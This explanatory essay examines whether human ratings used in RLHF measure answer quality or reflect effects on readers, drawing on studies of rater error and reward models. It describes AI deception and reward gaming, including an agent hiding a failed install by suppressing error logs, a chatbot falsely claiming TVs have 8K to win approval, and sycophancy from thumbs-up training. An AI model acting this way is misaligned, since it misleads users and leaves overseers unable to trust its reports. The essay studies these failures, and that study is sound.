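# Human ratings of AI answers: assessments of the answer or effects on the reader

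## How a reader's verdict becomes a reward

People rate AI answers by choosing between two of them, giving a score from 1 to 5, or giving a thumbs up or down. Companies use these ratings to train chatbots and to rank them against each other. Raters, paid or unpaid, normally judge an answer just after reading it, before they act on it or learn whether it was right. Their approval may be a measurement, with some error, of how good the answer was, or it may be a reaction that the answer produced in them.

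On Arena (formerly LMArena), a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, one answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The other correctly pointed out the difference in volume, but the visitor voted for the false answer. The error is large, since the round pan has a base of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan has 117. But someone who asks a chatbot this question probably doesn't know the answer, and unless they work out the two areas, they can judge the answers only by how they are presented. Surge AI, which published the case, attributes the vote to the winning answer's more confident look. Surge AI is inferring a stranger's motives, and it sells human rating data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are poor.

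Controlled studies make the inference plausible. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested answers from models that had hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. The researchers compared the errors crowdworkers marked with those they found in their own careful reading. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people in five groups judged moves in a puzzle game from the accompanying messages. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the message was generic and 36.4% when it was hedged.

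Trusting an assured tone can be reasonable, though. In an experiment that UC Irvine (2025) described, researchers matched the wording of answers to the model's internal confidence, and readers had more confidence in answers that opened with "I am sure" than in those that opened with "I am somewhat sure". We therefore cannot tell from a vote for the more assured answer whether the reader made sensible use of a clue or was won over by the tone.

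### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such verdicts into a reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to make its InstructGPT models. The researchers started with GPT-3, a model that had learned to continue text from the internet, and first trained it on example answers written by contractors so that it would respond to requests in roughly the right form.

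OpenAI then collected comparisons from about 40 contractors, whom it had chosen with a screening test. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the dataset records a winner and a loser for each. The researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives, and that sometimes every answer in the comparison is wrong.

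From these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model. This is a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how well people would rate the answer. The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

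Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives the probability that a rater will pick A as 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. During fitting, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. In the second case, the fitting procedure adjusts the reward model to narrow or reverse the gap between the scores.

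Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so a score has no meaning by itself. In *Rufus-Air*, an account of how a team at Amazon trained a model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one reward model to score answers from several public datasets of human preferences. Answers that raters had rejected in one dataset averaged 12.08, while those chosen in another averaged −4.23.

The formula also doesn't specify what the score measures. Truer answers will get higher fitted scores if readers tend to choose them, but if readers tend to choose answers that leave them feeling informed, those will score higher instead. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a good statistical fit cannot show whether readers are assessing the answer or responding to its effect on them.

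The last step trains the policy, which is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy can drift from the model it started as. In the form that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives, training maximizes the average of

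score(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. In practice the penalty on a single answer is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy has made it. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times likelier loses about 0.23 points of reward. The penalty is there because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) explains, the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. It slows the growth of any bias in the scores without removing the bias.

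The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in commercial systems as a continuing process in which teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models. However often they repeat it, nobody checks whether an answer is accurate unless a rater does so before ranking it.

The method still worked well. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where answers should have used only information from the user's text, the InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on approval evidently improved more than the answers' manner, although these rates also came from the contractors' judgments.

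### Correctness, rating and predicted rating

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three easily confused quantities. True correctness (or quality, where no single answer is correct) is what the developer wants. Establishing it may take several experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do at scale. The rating is one person's judgment of the answer, usually made in a hurry. The predicted rating is the reward model's output, and the only one of the three that the policy trains against.

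The cake pans example shows how an answer's correctness, its rating and its predicted rating can differ. The visitor voted for the false answer, so the rating didn't match correctness. A reward model trained on many votes like this may also score the false answer higher, because it has learned to predict how people vote. Suppose another answer gives the correct areas and then repeats them under six headings. If answers with headings tended to get more votes in the training data, the reward model may score this one highly, while a reader finds it tiresome and votes it down. The predicted rating would then differ from the reader's rating for a reason unrelated to correctness.

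Wen and colleagues measured these relations for programming tasks. Their evaluators, students with Python experience, judged programs mostly by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers imitated this habit with an automatic reward that a program earned by passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than the program's actual correctness did. The reward correlated with the verdicts at 0.59, while correctness, defined as passing all the tests (34 on average), correlated at only 0.49. Two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

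InstructGPT's reward model picked the contractors' preferred answer about 72% of the time, and about 70% of the time for contractors whose rankings it had not been trained on. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. A reward model can therefore predict a rater's choice nearly as well as another rater can, but these figures don't measure how often the raters were right.

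### Who gives the ratings

Paid annotators follow written instructions and usually judge answers to questions that somebody else asked. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted and to skip prompts that were too unclear. They acknowledged that an annotator's guess could differ from the user's intention. For a time they also asked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. Any verdict given at the time of reading has this limit.

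The time annotators spend on each answer varies by project. Wen and colleagues gave paid evaluators three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a program. Their task was narrower than most annotators', since they judged only whether the answer was correct, and they earned more when they judged correctly. An annotator who ranks answers by overall quality has to weigh correctness against everything else, and may give it little weight. Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores with separate marks for ten types of error and found that a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did.

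People who use a chatbot for their own purposes know what they wanted, which an annotator has to guess, but they have no instructions and no duty to check anything. Most of the time they see one answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which they can ignore. Sometimes the product shows two answers and asks them to choose. Lambert reproduces a pair from ChatGPT with content so similar that the choice could give little information. He also notes that the way a product presents an answer can affect the judgment. For example, users may think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

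Visitors to Arena type their own prompt, read two answers side by side and vote. Model names appear only afterwards, so a brand cannot sway the vote directly. The criterion is rather loose. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", while Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* tells them to vote for the one they prefer. Visitors are unpaid, and the company, under its earlier name LMArena, told them that they could declare a tie, mark both answers as bad or not vote at all if unsure. Surge AI puts their reading time at two seconds, which seems more like a jibe than a measurement. Still, visitors have little reason to spend ten minutes checking an answer, and Arena itself applies statistical corrections for style.

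### Where human ratings enter now

In early 2023, RLHF was almost all the public knew about how chatbots were trained to behave. It is now one of several methods. Lambert's textbook, also known as The RLHF Book, lists it alongside training on example answers and training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. AI judges have also taken over some of the work of comparing answers.

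Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air in eight stages, putting those with the most reliable automatic checks early. RLHF comes last and targets open-ended quality, which no program can verify. They put it there because a learned reward is especially easy for a policy to exploit, and a late stage leaves less time for that. They collected no new human verdicts. Instead of hiring annotators, they used an existing public reward model, so any human judgment in the reward came indirectly through that model. They found that a higher score from it did not always mean a better answer, and they added a penalty for length.

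Other developers still buy or gather new ratings. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, and he calls a contract of about $500,000 for six weeks of preference data small. The balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that a ChatGPT update that made the model sycophantic had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. The company also looks at these ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns when it tests a new model on a small share of its users, so approval can influence which model people get as well as how it was trained.

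Public votes also matter commercially. Arena shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture by Lambert, reports that Arena's business of testing models for companies reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within about eight months.

Because of this division of labor, human approval now counts most for the tone of a reply, the clarity of an explanation or the merit of a poem. In these cases a developer has no independent way to check whether the raters were right, and for some of them it is doubtful that "right" means anything beyond what readers like.

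### Three positions

On the measurement view, approval is an imperfect measure of a quality the answer has whether or not a particular reader notices it. On the effect view, approval is a state the answer causes in the reader, so rewarding approval means rewarding whatever causes that state. On the mixed view, approval is always an effect. It is also what makes an answer good for some aims, such as amusing the reader, but it is only a sign of quality for others, such as getting the size of a pan right.

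## The view that approval measures the answer's quality

Most people who build on human ratings take the measurement view for granted. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early OpenAI model that searched the web and answered with references, and reports that human feedback let the team "directly optimize answer quality". *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) adjusts Arena's scores to better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability". Both teams assume that the quality exists before anyone votes on it. They know raters make mistakes but expect careful design and statistics to reduce those errors.

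### Judging is easier than producing

A model trained only to imitate answers that people have written is unlikely to do much better than those people. Ratings offer a way past this limit. Lambert argues that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. For example, someone who can't write a web application will still notice that a button does nothing.

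WebGPT provides some evidence for this view. Contractors first answered questions using a browsing tool, and the model learned to imitate them. Nakano and colleagues then trained a reward model on raters' comparisons of answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers and the reward model selected one. Raters preferred the selected answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, while imitation alone would not be expected to exceed 50%. The model therefore learned something from the comparisons that it had not learned from the contractors' examples. However, the same rating procedure was used for both training and evaluation, so we can't tell from the 56% figure whether raters were recognizing better answers or just more appealing ones.

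The argument also depends on the rater being able to see the flaw. Comparing two cake pans takes a minute of arithmetic, which a hurried visitor may skip. Even Nakano and colleagues' trained contractors found it hard to spot subtle fabrications.

### Raters with time and sources

WebGPT's contractors assessed the answers rather than just reacting to them. They averaged about ten minutes per comparison and worked from a 17-page manual. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and all had passed a paid trial in which the researchers checked their work by hand. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing.

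The full procedure had seven steps. Contractors read the question, then the first answer and its references. They rated how trustworthy the references were, then marked whether each claim was relevant and how well it was supported. They did the same for the second answer, compared the two on several criteria, and only then gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, though, they had to complete every step in only a tenth of the comparisons. In the rest, only the verdict was required.

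Contractors checked whether a claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. They didn't have to find out whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues chose this narrower question because independent research would have been difficult and subjective, whereas two people can compare a claim with a quoted passage in much the same way. They acknowledged that a model can win approval by choosing one-sided references that raters find convincing.

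Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about as often without these extra procedures. The tasks and the treatment of ties differ too much for a fair comparison, but there is no sign in these figures that the procedures greatly increased agreement.

Expertise may matter more. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to compare AI answers about scientific literature. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more likely to win, and irrelevant or contradictory ones made it less likely by about the same amount. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied the general public's votes on models that search the web, and found that irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. *SciArena* also removed most formatting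 from its answers, so the difference may not be due to expertise alone.

### What averaging removes

Even careless ratings can be informative in large numbers, provided that people make different mistakes. Suppose that each rating is a sum:

rating = quality + error shared by all raters + individual error

Suppose answer A deserves 7 points out of 10 and answer B deserves 6. Assume for now that there is no shared error, and that individual errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one person rates each answer, A gets the higher rating about 64% of the time. The standard deviation of an average of n ratings is 2/√n, so with 100 ratings per answer it falls to 0.2 points, and A has the higher average more than 99.9% of the time.

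Now suppose that B is full of headings and every rater gives it an extra 1.5 points for looking thorough. B's ratings then center on 7.5, above A's 7. B wins about 57% of the time with one rating per answer and about 96% of the time with 100, so collecting more ratings makes the wrong result more likely.

LMArena presented its anonymous models, varied prompts and changing voters as ways to reduce bias. Such variety helps when people's errors differ. But *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that each Arena prompt normally gets only one vote, so other votes on the same answers can't correct a mistaken one. Instead, a model's lucky and unlucky votes cancel out over thousands of prompts. The resulting ranking seems robust. It changed little when the researchers corrected for close relationships between models, although Arena's scores had understated the gap between versions of the same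 model by about 9%.

A reward model trained on many comparisons similarly learns raters' widespread liking for headings, but not mistakes that are unrelated to the text, because those form no pattern.

### Correcting a known bias

Biased ratings can still be useful once the bias has been measured against something constant. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for such a bias in Arena, using 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Measurable changes in the prompts or the website did not explain the rise, so the voters had probably become harder to please.

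Comparisons were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Choosing between two answers on the same screen doesn't require a remembered standard of what is acceptable, which is a good reason to train on comparisons instead of scores. Chen and colleagues also corrected for the drift toward harsher verdicts. For each model, they used votes on other models to estimate the monthly drift, then subtracted it. The average upward trend in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

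The correction worked because the unchanged models served as a known reference, but there is no such reference for length. Li and colleagues can estimate how strongly votes follow length and adjust for it, but they acknowledge that the reasoning that makes an answer longer may also make it better. The drift also fits the effect view fairly well, since people became less satisfied with answers from the same models as better ones became common.

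### Three conditions for a valid rating

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that many ratings reflect genuine preferences, but they set out the conditions under which the standard approach would be sound:

- Raters share an understanding of what they are judging.
- They hold stable attitudes, which persist over time and across contexts.
- The procedure captures those attitudes without systematic distortion.

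When all of these hold, disagreement is mostly random error and averaging recovers the signal. But if some raters take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean comforting, the average mixes two different qualities. If attitudes are unstable, there may be no settled opinion to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues found one annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. And if the procedure pushes everyone's ratings in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the error.

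Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many rating tasks plausibly meet the conditions, especially when one answer is clearly better. Their doubts mainly concern questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. Defenders of current practice can reply that a statistical model with extra terms for individual annotators and questions would account for the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but object that no model can extract a preference from the response of someone who had none.

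Ratings that meet these conditions could still fail to measure an answer's quality, because the conditions concern whether a rating captures what the rater thinks, and the rater can be wrong. The visitor who voted for the false answer about cake pans may have understood the task, held a firm opinion and expressed it accurately. To find out whether approval reflects quality, researchers have to compare it with something else.

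### How often crowds agree with experts

Defenders of public voting have long relied on a comparison in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), in which graduate students at Berkeley rejudged a sample of Arena battles without knowing which models had written the answers. The students fact-checked with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases. Two students agreed with each other in 90% of the battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and in 79% of those between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Chiang and colleagues attributed the remaining gap between voters and students mostly to voters' mistakes and to factual errors the voters had overlooked.

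These results are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won between 76% and 89% of the battles whoever was judging. If a voter and an expert each picked it that often but otherwise chose at random, and neither declared a tie, they would agree in about 67% to 75% of cases. Much of the measured agreement could therefore reflect a shared view of which model was better, which is what a leaderboard requires. The agreement is weaker evidence that a single vote identifies the better answer, which matters for reward models because they are trained on single votes.

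Later studies mostly found similar or lower agreement. On Search Arena, experts agreed with users in 68% of 100 sampled cases without ties, where chance would give 50%. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the preferred answer as objectively correct, and they point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. Some of the disagreement may therefore be the experts' error.

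Specialists judging in their own field are more consistent. In SciArena, two experts from closely related areas agreed 82% of the time, and experts who judged the same answers again after at least two weeks repeated their verdict 94% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also reviewed 133 votes from the wider research community and considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% open to dispute and 9% wrong. They knew how each person had voted, which may have made them lenient.

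Other researchers have compared ratings with checks that don't rely on a second person's preference. Agreement was high in *WebCraftBench* (2026), where people could try the product. Scores from automated software tests matched people's choice between two web applications in 168 of 197 pairs, or 85%. Among the 50 pairs with the largest differences in score, the only mismatch came from a rater who chose a polished application that crashed when performing its main function. Agreement was lower for text answers in a small experiment in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). Annotators called the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they chose the answer that an AI judge had scored higher for correctness 72% of the time.

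In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared people's votes on chatbots with the chatbots' results on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors to a conference and a website voted on them. The chatbots' ratings from these votes had a correlation of 0.73 with their benchmark progress. Competition mathematics was an exception, and the chatbot with the best score on one such test came eighth in the voting. The agents then received the votes and trained their chatbots further. After adjustment for style, eight of the ten chatbots improved their ratings relative to a fixed reference model, but changes in ratings had no clear relationship with changes in benchmark results. Both correlations are imprecise because there were only ten chatbots. Still, the second result is a problem for the view that approval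 measures quality, because chatbots that gained more approval did not clearly make more progress on the benchmarks.

### What the view concedes

Surge AI's remark about two-second reading times implies that voters hardly read the answers. Huang and colleagues included battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks, so these voters were not clicking at random. But it is much easier to notice that an answer is off-topic than that it is false.

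Arena concedes that votes may not always reflect factuality, because people find it hard to evaluate and checking claims by hand is slow. It has added an optional ranking that combines votes with a separate measure of factuality. Lambert concedes that preferences change over time, depend on how a question is framed, and have several dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number.

None of this refutes the measurement view, since every instrument has errors. Stronger evidence against it would be that votes did no better than chance on questions whose answers readers can't easily check, or that extra time and sources brought raters no closer to the truth. The strongest evidence would be that training on approval raises ratings without improving correctness. A correction estimated from answers produced before training might then fail on those produced afterward, because training would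 have favored answers that raters misjudge.

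## The view that approval is an outcome in the reader's mind

An answer affects its rating only through what it leads the rater to believe or feel, so training can favor answers that raters misjudge. Suppose a chatbot tells two shoppers, in the same words, that a television has 8K resolution. The claim is true in one shop and false in the other, and neither shopper can check. If the shoppers are otherwise alike, they will give the answer the same rating.

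If the chatbot makes the claim more convincingly, both ratings will rise, even though only one of the answers is true. In the puzzle-game experiment described earlier, hedged wording made people less likely to approve of a wrong move. A chatbot also gains no approval by correcting an error that no reader would have noticed.

Truth influences ratings when readers can detect it. They may notice that a claim is false because it contradicts something they know or fails when they try it. On the effect view, though, accuracy is rewarded only when it helps produce a favorable state of mind.

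Defenders of the measurement view can answer that every measurement is an effect. Heat makes the liquid in a thermometer rise, and we trust the reading because little else moves the liquid. But the reading would be much less reliable if someone paid for high temperatures could hold a match to the bulb. Defenders of the effect view therefore have to show that a chatbot can raise its ratings without improving its answers, and that training rewards it for doing so.

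### The benefit a reader expects

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a mathematical account of how this happens with answers that people act on. They argue that the usefulness of such an answer isn't a property of the text, because it depends on what the reader does next and how that turns out. At reading time none of this has happened yet, so the reader can only predict it. Liang and colleagues call the predicted benefit the foresight value. In simplified form, it is a sum over the situations the reader might be in:

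foresight value = sum of (probability the reader gives to a situation × benefit the reader would get in it)

The benefit depends on what the reader will decide to do. The probabilities are the ones the reader holds after reading the answer, which may have changed them.

Liang and colleagues argue that a reader's state of mind should affect the predicted outcome only through the reader's decisions. They don't object to answers that change those decisions, since that is what advice is for. Believing that a television has 8K may lead someone to buy it, but it doesn't sharpen the picture. The foresight value still rises with the belief.

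The main test case is an online shop where a chatbot can see the features of three products and the customer can't. The customer's benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature. For buying a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so it is at most 1. In one conversation, the customer needed 8K resolution and none of the televisions had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while one trained on ratings given after a simulated purchase said that none did.

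Suppose the customer is 80% sure that the false claim is true and would buy the cheaper of the two sets. (The 80% is an invented figure.) The foresight value is then

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

After the honest answer, the customer would buy nothing and expect 0. At reading time, the false answer therefore looks better by 0.6, although the purchase will bring −1. Other levels of belief give other values:

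| Answer | Customer's belief that the set has 8K | Expected benefit | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: none has 8K | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| False claim, barely convincing | 50% | 0 | −1 |
| False claim, fairly convincing | 80% | 0.6 | −1 |
| False claim, very convincing | 95% | 0.9 | −1 |
| True claim, fairly convincing | 80% | 0.6 | 1 |

With these payoffs, a false claim gets a higher rating than the honest answer if the customer thinks the claim is more likely true than not. A true claim that is equally convincing has the same expected benefit, so the two get the same rating.

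If we treat the benefits as scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.6 means 65% of customers would prefer the false answer to the honest one. If they judged by the actual result, the difference would be −1 and only 27% would prefer the false answer.

Careful wording on the rating form doesn't solve this. Liang and colleagues had a language model play the customers and gave it a scale whose top score was for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information". But a customer who can't see the products' features can only judge accuracy by how believable the chatbot was.

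Sometimes the customer's trust is justified. If such claims were true 80% of the time, customers could reasonably believe them with 80% confidence, and those who acted on them would gain 0.6 on average, as they expected. Approval would then be a fair measurement across many purchases. But since claiming 8K earns 0.6 and admitting that nothing qualifies earns 0, training would push the chatbot to make the claim in every shop. If half the shops had no 8K television, only half the claims would be true and the average benefit would fall to 0. Customers who hadn't noticed the change would still expect 0.6.

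The foresight value doesn't explain every misplaced rating. A reader who already holds a false belief may approve of an answer that repeats it, even though the answer hasn't changed the belief. People may also give a high rating because a chatbot was polite. These ratings are reactions to the answer, but they aren't predictions distorted by it.

### When raters see only part of what happened

People often rate an AI system without seeing everything it did. ChatGPT's users, for instance, can give a thumbs up without seeing the web pages it consulted. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF does in such cases. It starts from an earlier result that favors the measurement view. If raters see everything that happened and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons are enough to determine how good each course of events is relative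 to the others, and therefore to find the best policy.

Lang and colleagues then change one assumption, so that the rater sees only a record, such as a log of messages, and has to guess what happened. The rater considers the events that could have produced the record, judges how likely each one is, and rates the record by their average value, weighted by likelihood. Standard RLHF treats these ratings as if the rater had seen everything, so it favors the policy whose records look best.

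To describe what goes wrong, Lang and colleagues define two errors. Overestimation is the average amount by which a policy's results look better than they are, and underestimation is the average amount by which they look worse. For answers that are simply right or wrong, raters overestimate whenever they accept a wrong one. Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with the truly best policy and name two failures:

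- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the trained policy more than they would the best one, and it looks better to them.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the trained policy less than they would the best one, but its results are actually worse.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur under certain conditions. The same events must always leave the same record, and training must have found a policy that looks as good as possible. That policy must not be truly best, and the truly best policy must not look best. The main step of the proof is short:

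apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the left side is larger for the trained policy. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an AI agent that installs drivers for a graphics chip and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers alone is worth 1 point, and a visible failure to install CUDA brings the total to −4. But the agent can also suppress error messages, and then a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −5, because the rater dislikes concealment, and the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a log without errors hides one. The rater will value that log at

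0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2

Hiding the failure therefore looks 3.8 points better than showing it, although it is 1 point worse. With these values, hiding it would look better unless the rater's suspicion rose above about 83%.

In the example of overjustification, the agent installs NumPy, a numerical package that normally installs without any message. If the rater suspects that silence means the agent skipped the task, the agent can earn a better rating by switching on a long, detailed log. The rater can see from the log that the installation worked, but would rather not read it. Pursuing approval here makes the rater's belief more accurate, but it also takes some of their time and annoys them a little.

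In Daniel Filan's interview *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who worked on the paper, sees the incentive to inform raters of good work as a counterweight to the incentive to deceive them. Filan points out that a rater who expects deception encourages the agent to spend effort on proof, while a trusting rater encourages it to deceive. Raters would need a level of suspicion that suits the agent it produces, but they have to give their ratings before that agent is fully trained.

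Emmons says that neither failure would occur if raters always had accurate beliefs about how good the results were. But raters who reason carefully can still be wrong when they lack evidence. If a robot cleans a room that has no camera, even a perfect reasoner can't tell how well it cleaned.

The theorem supports the effect view most directly for agents whose work is partly out of sight. It applies less clearly to ordinary answers, which readers can see in full. The visitor who voted for the wrong answer about cake pans had all the relevant numbers and only needed to work out the areas. Emmons says he also had such limits of reasoning in mind, but that the paper contains nothing precise about them. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and complete optimization, and it doesn't establish how large the failures will be.

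Lang and colleagues also offer some hope for the measurement view. A developer who knows how raters form their beliefs can sometimes work backward from the ratings to what the raters actually value. Emmons gives the example of a broken camera that swaps red and blue. If a rater using it seems to prefer blue, we can infer that they prefer red. Lang and colleagues tried this kind of correction in four small simulations where standard RLHF had failed to find the best policy, and it succeeded in three. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information to determine what the rater valued. The simulations also supplied the rater's exact beliefs, which no developer has for real people.

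### Is there a reader inside the reward model?

The main objection to the effect view is that the reward depends only on the text, so it seems to concern only the answer's content. When a reward model scores the policy's answers, there is usually no live reader whose beliefs could change, and the same answer to the same question always gets the same score.

Supporters of this view reply that the reward model learned its scores from readers' reactions. In the shopping example, 65% of customers preferred the false answer, so a reward model fitted to their choices would score it 0.6 higher than the honest one. That gap measures the difference in what customers expected, not in what they got. The chatbot can earn this reward without misleading anyone new, because the score already reflects how earlier readers reacted on average.

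The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* reaches the same conclusion. One participant suggests collecting ratings in advance, so that the model can't learn from a rater's reactions to its own answers, but then realizes that the model would learn to exploit the reward model as it would have exploited the rater. The dialogue starts from a related argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that, because people's rating errors are systematic, the best prediction of their ratings has to include the errors.

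A few well-informed raters may not be enough to correct the stored reader. Suppose some raters know that no television has 8K and judge the answers by what will happen to a customer who believes them. By the earlier calculation, 27% of these raters would choose the false answer, compared with 65% of uninformed raters. The false answer would still get the higher score if more than about 61% of all raters were uninformed.

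The objection is right that a fixed reward model limits what a chatbot can exploit. The chatbot can't take advantage of one rater's mood or try a different argument when a rater hesitates. But this doesn't mean that the reward concerns content rather than effect. Being convincing to most readers is a property of a text, just as being easy to read is, and we can't explain either property without mentioning readers.

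A reward model predicts a reader's judgments, but its scores may still measure quality, depending on what the reader was able to detect. Similarly, a program fitted to radiologists' verdicts on X-rays predicts what an average radiologist would say, and it can be a good measure of disease if the radiologists are good at recognizing disease.

We can test this view by checking whether the score would change if the imagined reader already knew the truth. A developer could show the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters, give only one group the correct facts, and fit a reward model to each group's choices. Raters who know the facts may find even a correct answer useless, so both groups should judge the answers on behalf of someone who needs the information.

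In the shopping example, the false claim's score relative to the honest answer would fall from 0.6 to −1. The score of a true claim that customers had believed with 80% confidence would rise from 0.6 to 1. Both changes would show that the original score depended on what readers believed, though only the false claim had benefited from a mistake. A limerick's score should stay about the same, since there may be no relevant facts to reveal. If revealing the facts didn't change the scores of factual answers either, that would support the measurement view, because the uninformed raters would already have been responding to the truth or to reliable signs of it.

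The test works only where somebody knows the truth. On an open scientific question or a forecast, a developer has no facts to give the second group.

### Selection and aim

Training may select answers for their effect on readers without giving the model the aim of producing that effect. The arguments so far support only the claim about selection. The WebGPT experiment described earlier shows how selection can happen without that aim. Its reward model chose among answers from a model that hadn't learned from the reward model's scores. If the reward model scored confident answers higher, readers would have received more confident answers, even though the model writing them had no reason to aim at confidence.

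RLHF changes the model that writes the answers, but it can do so by reinforcing habits. If answers that state a guess as a fact tend to score well, the model will state guesses as facts more often, whether or not it represents anything about the reader's beliefs. Emmons says he and his colleagues deliberately defined deceptive inflation without reference to what goes on inside the agent. He and Filan discuss a robot that opens a refrigerator door, which for some reason makes its owner believe the robot has cleaned the house. Even if the robot doesn't represent this belief, training will make it open the door more often when doing so earns a thumbs up.

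The claim about what a model aims for needs further assumptions. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant distinguishes having a concept of what people want from using that concept as a goal. A model could understand what makes people happy and still pursue high ratings. This participant expects heavy training on ratings to have that result, because whenever ratings and people's real wishes differ, pursuing the ratings brings more reward. The other participant is less sure, because a model might learn simpler lessons, such as not harming people, before it could represent the rating process in detail, and those lessons might last.

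They agree that the problem would largely disappear if raters knew everything. Even then, the ratings wouldn't determine which goal the model learned, because a model whose goal was people's happiness and one whose goal was ratings indicating happiness would have earned the same reward during training.

Whether the chatbot followed a habit or pursued a goal makes no difference to a customer who buys the wrong television. It matters more to a developer, because a habit that worked in training may fail in a new situation, whereas a model that aimed at approval could look for new ways to get it.

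### What this means for a system that only answers questions

An AI system that can only answer questions, and can't spend money or operate machines, can still affect the world because people act on what it tells them. A good answer helps in the same way. The effect view adds that the content of an answer may depend on the reaction it is likely to cause.

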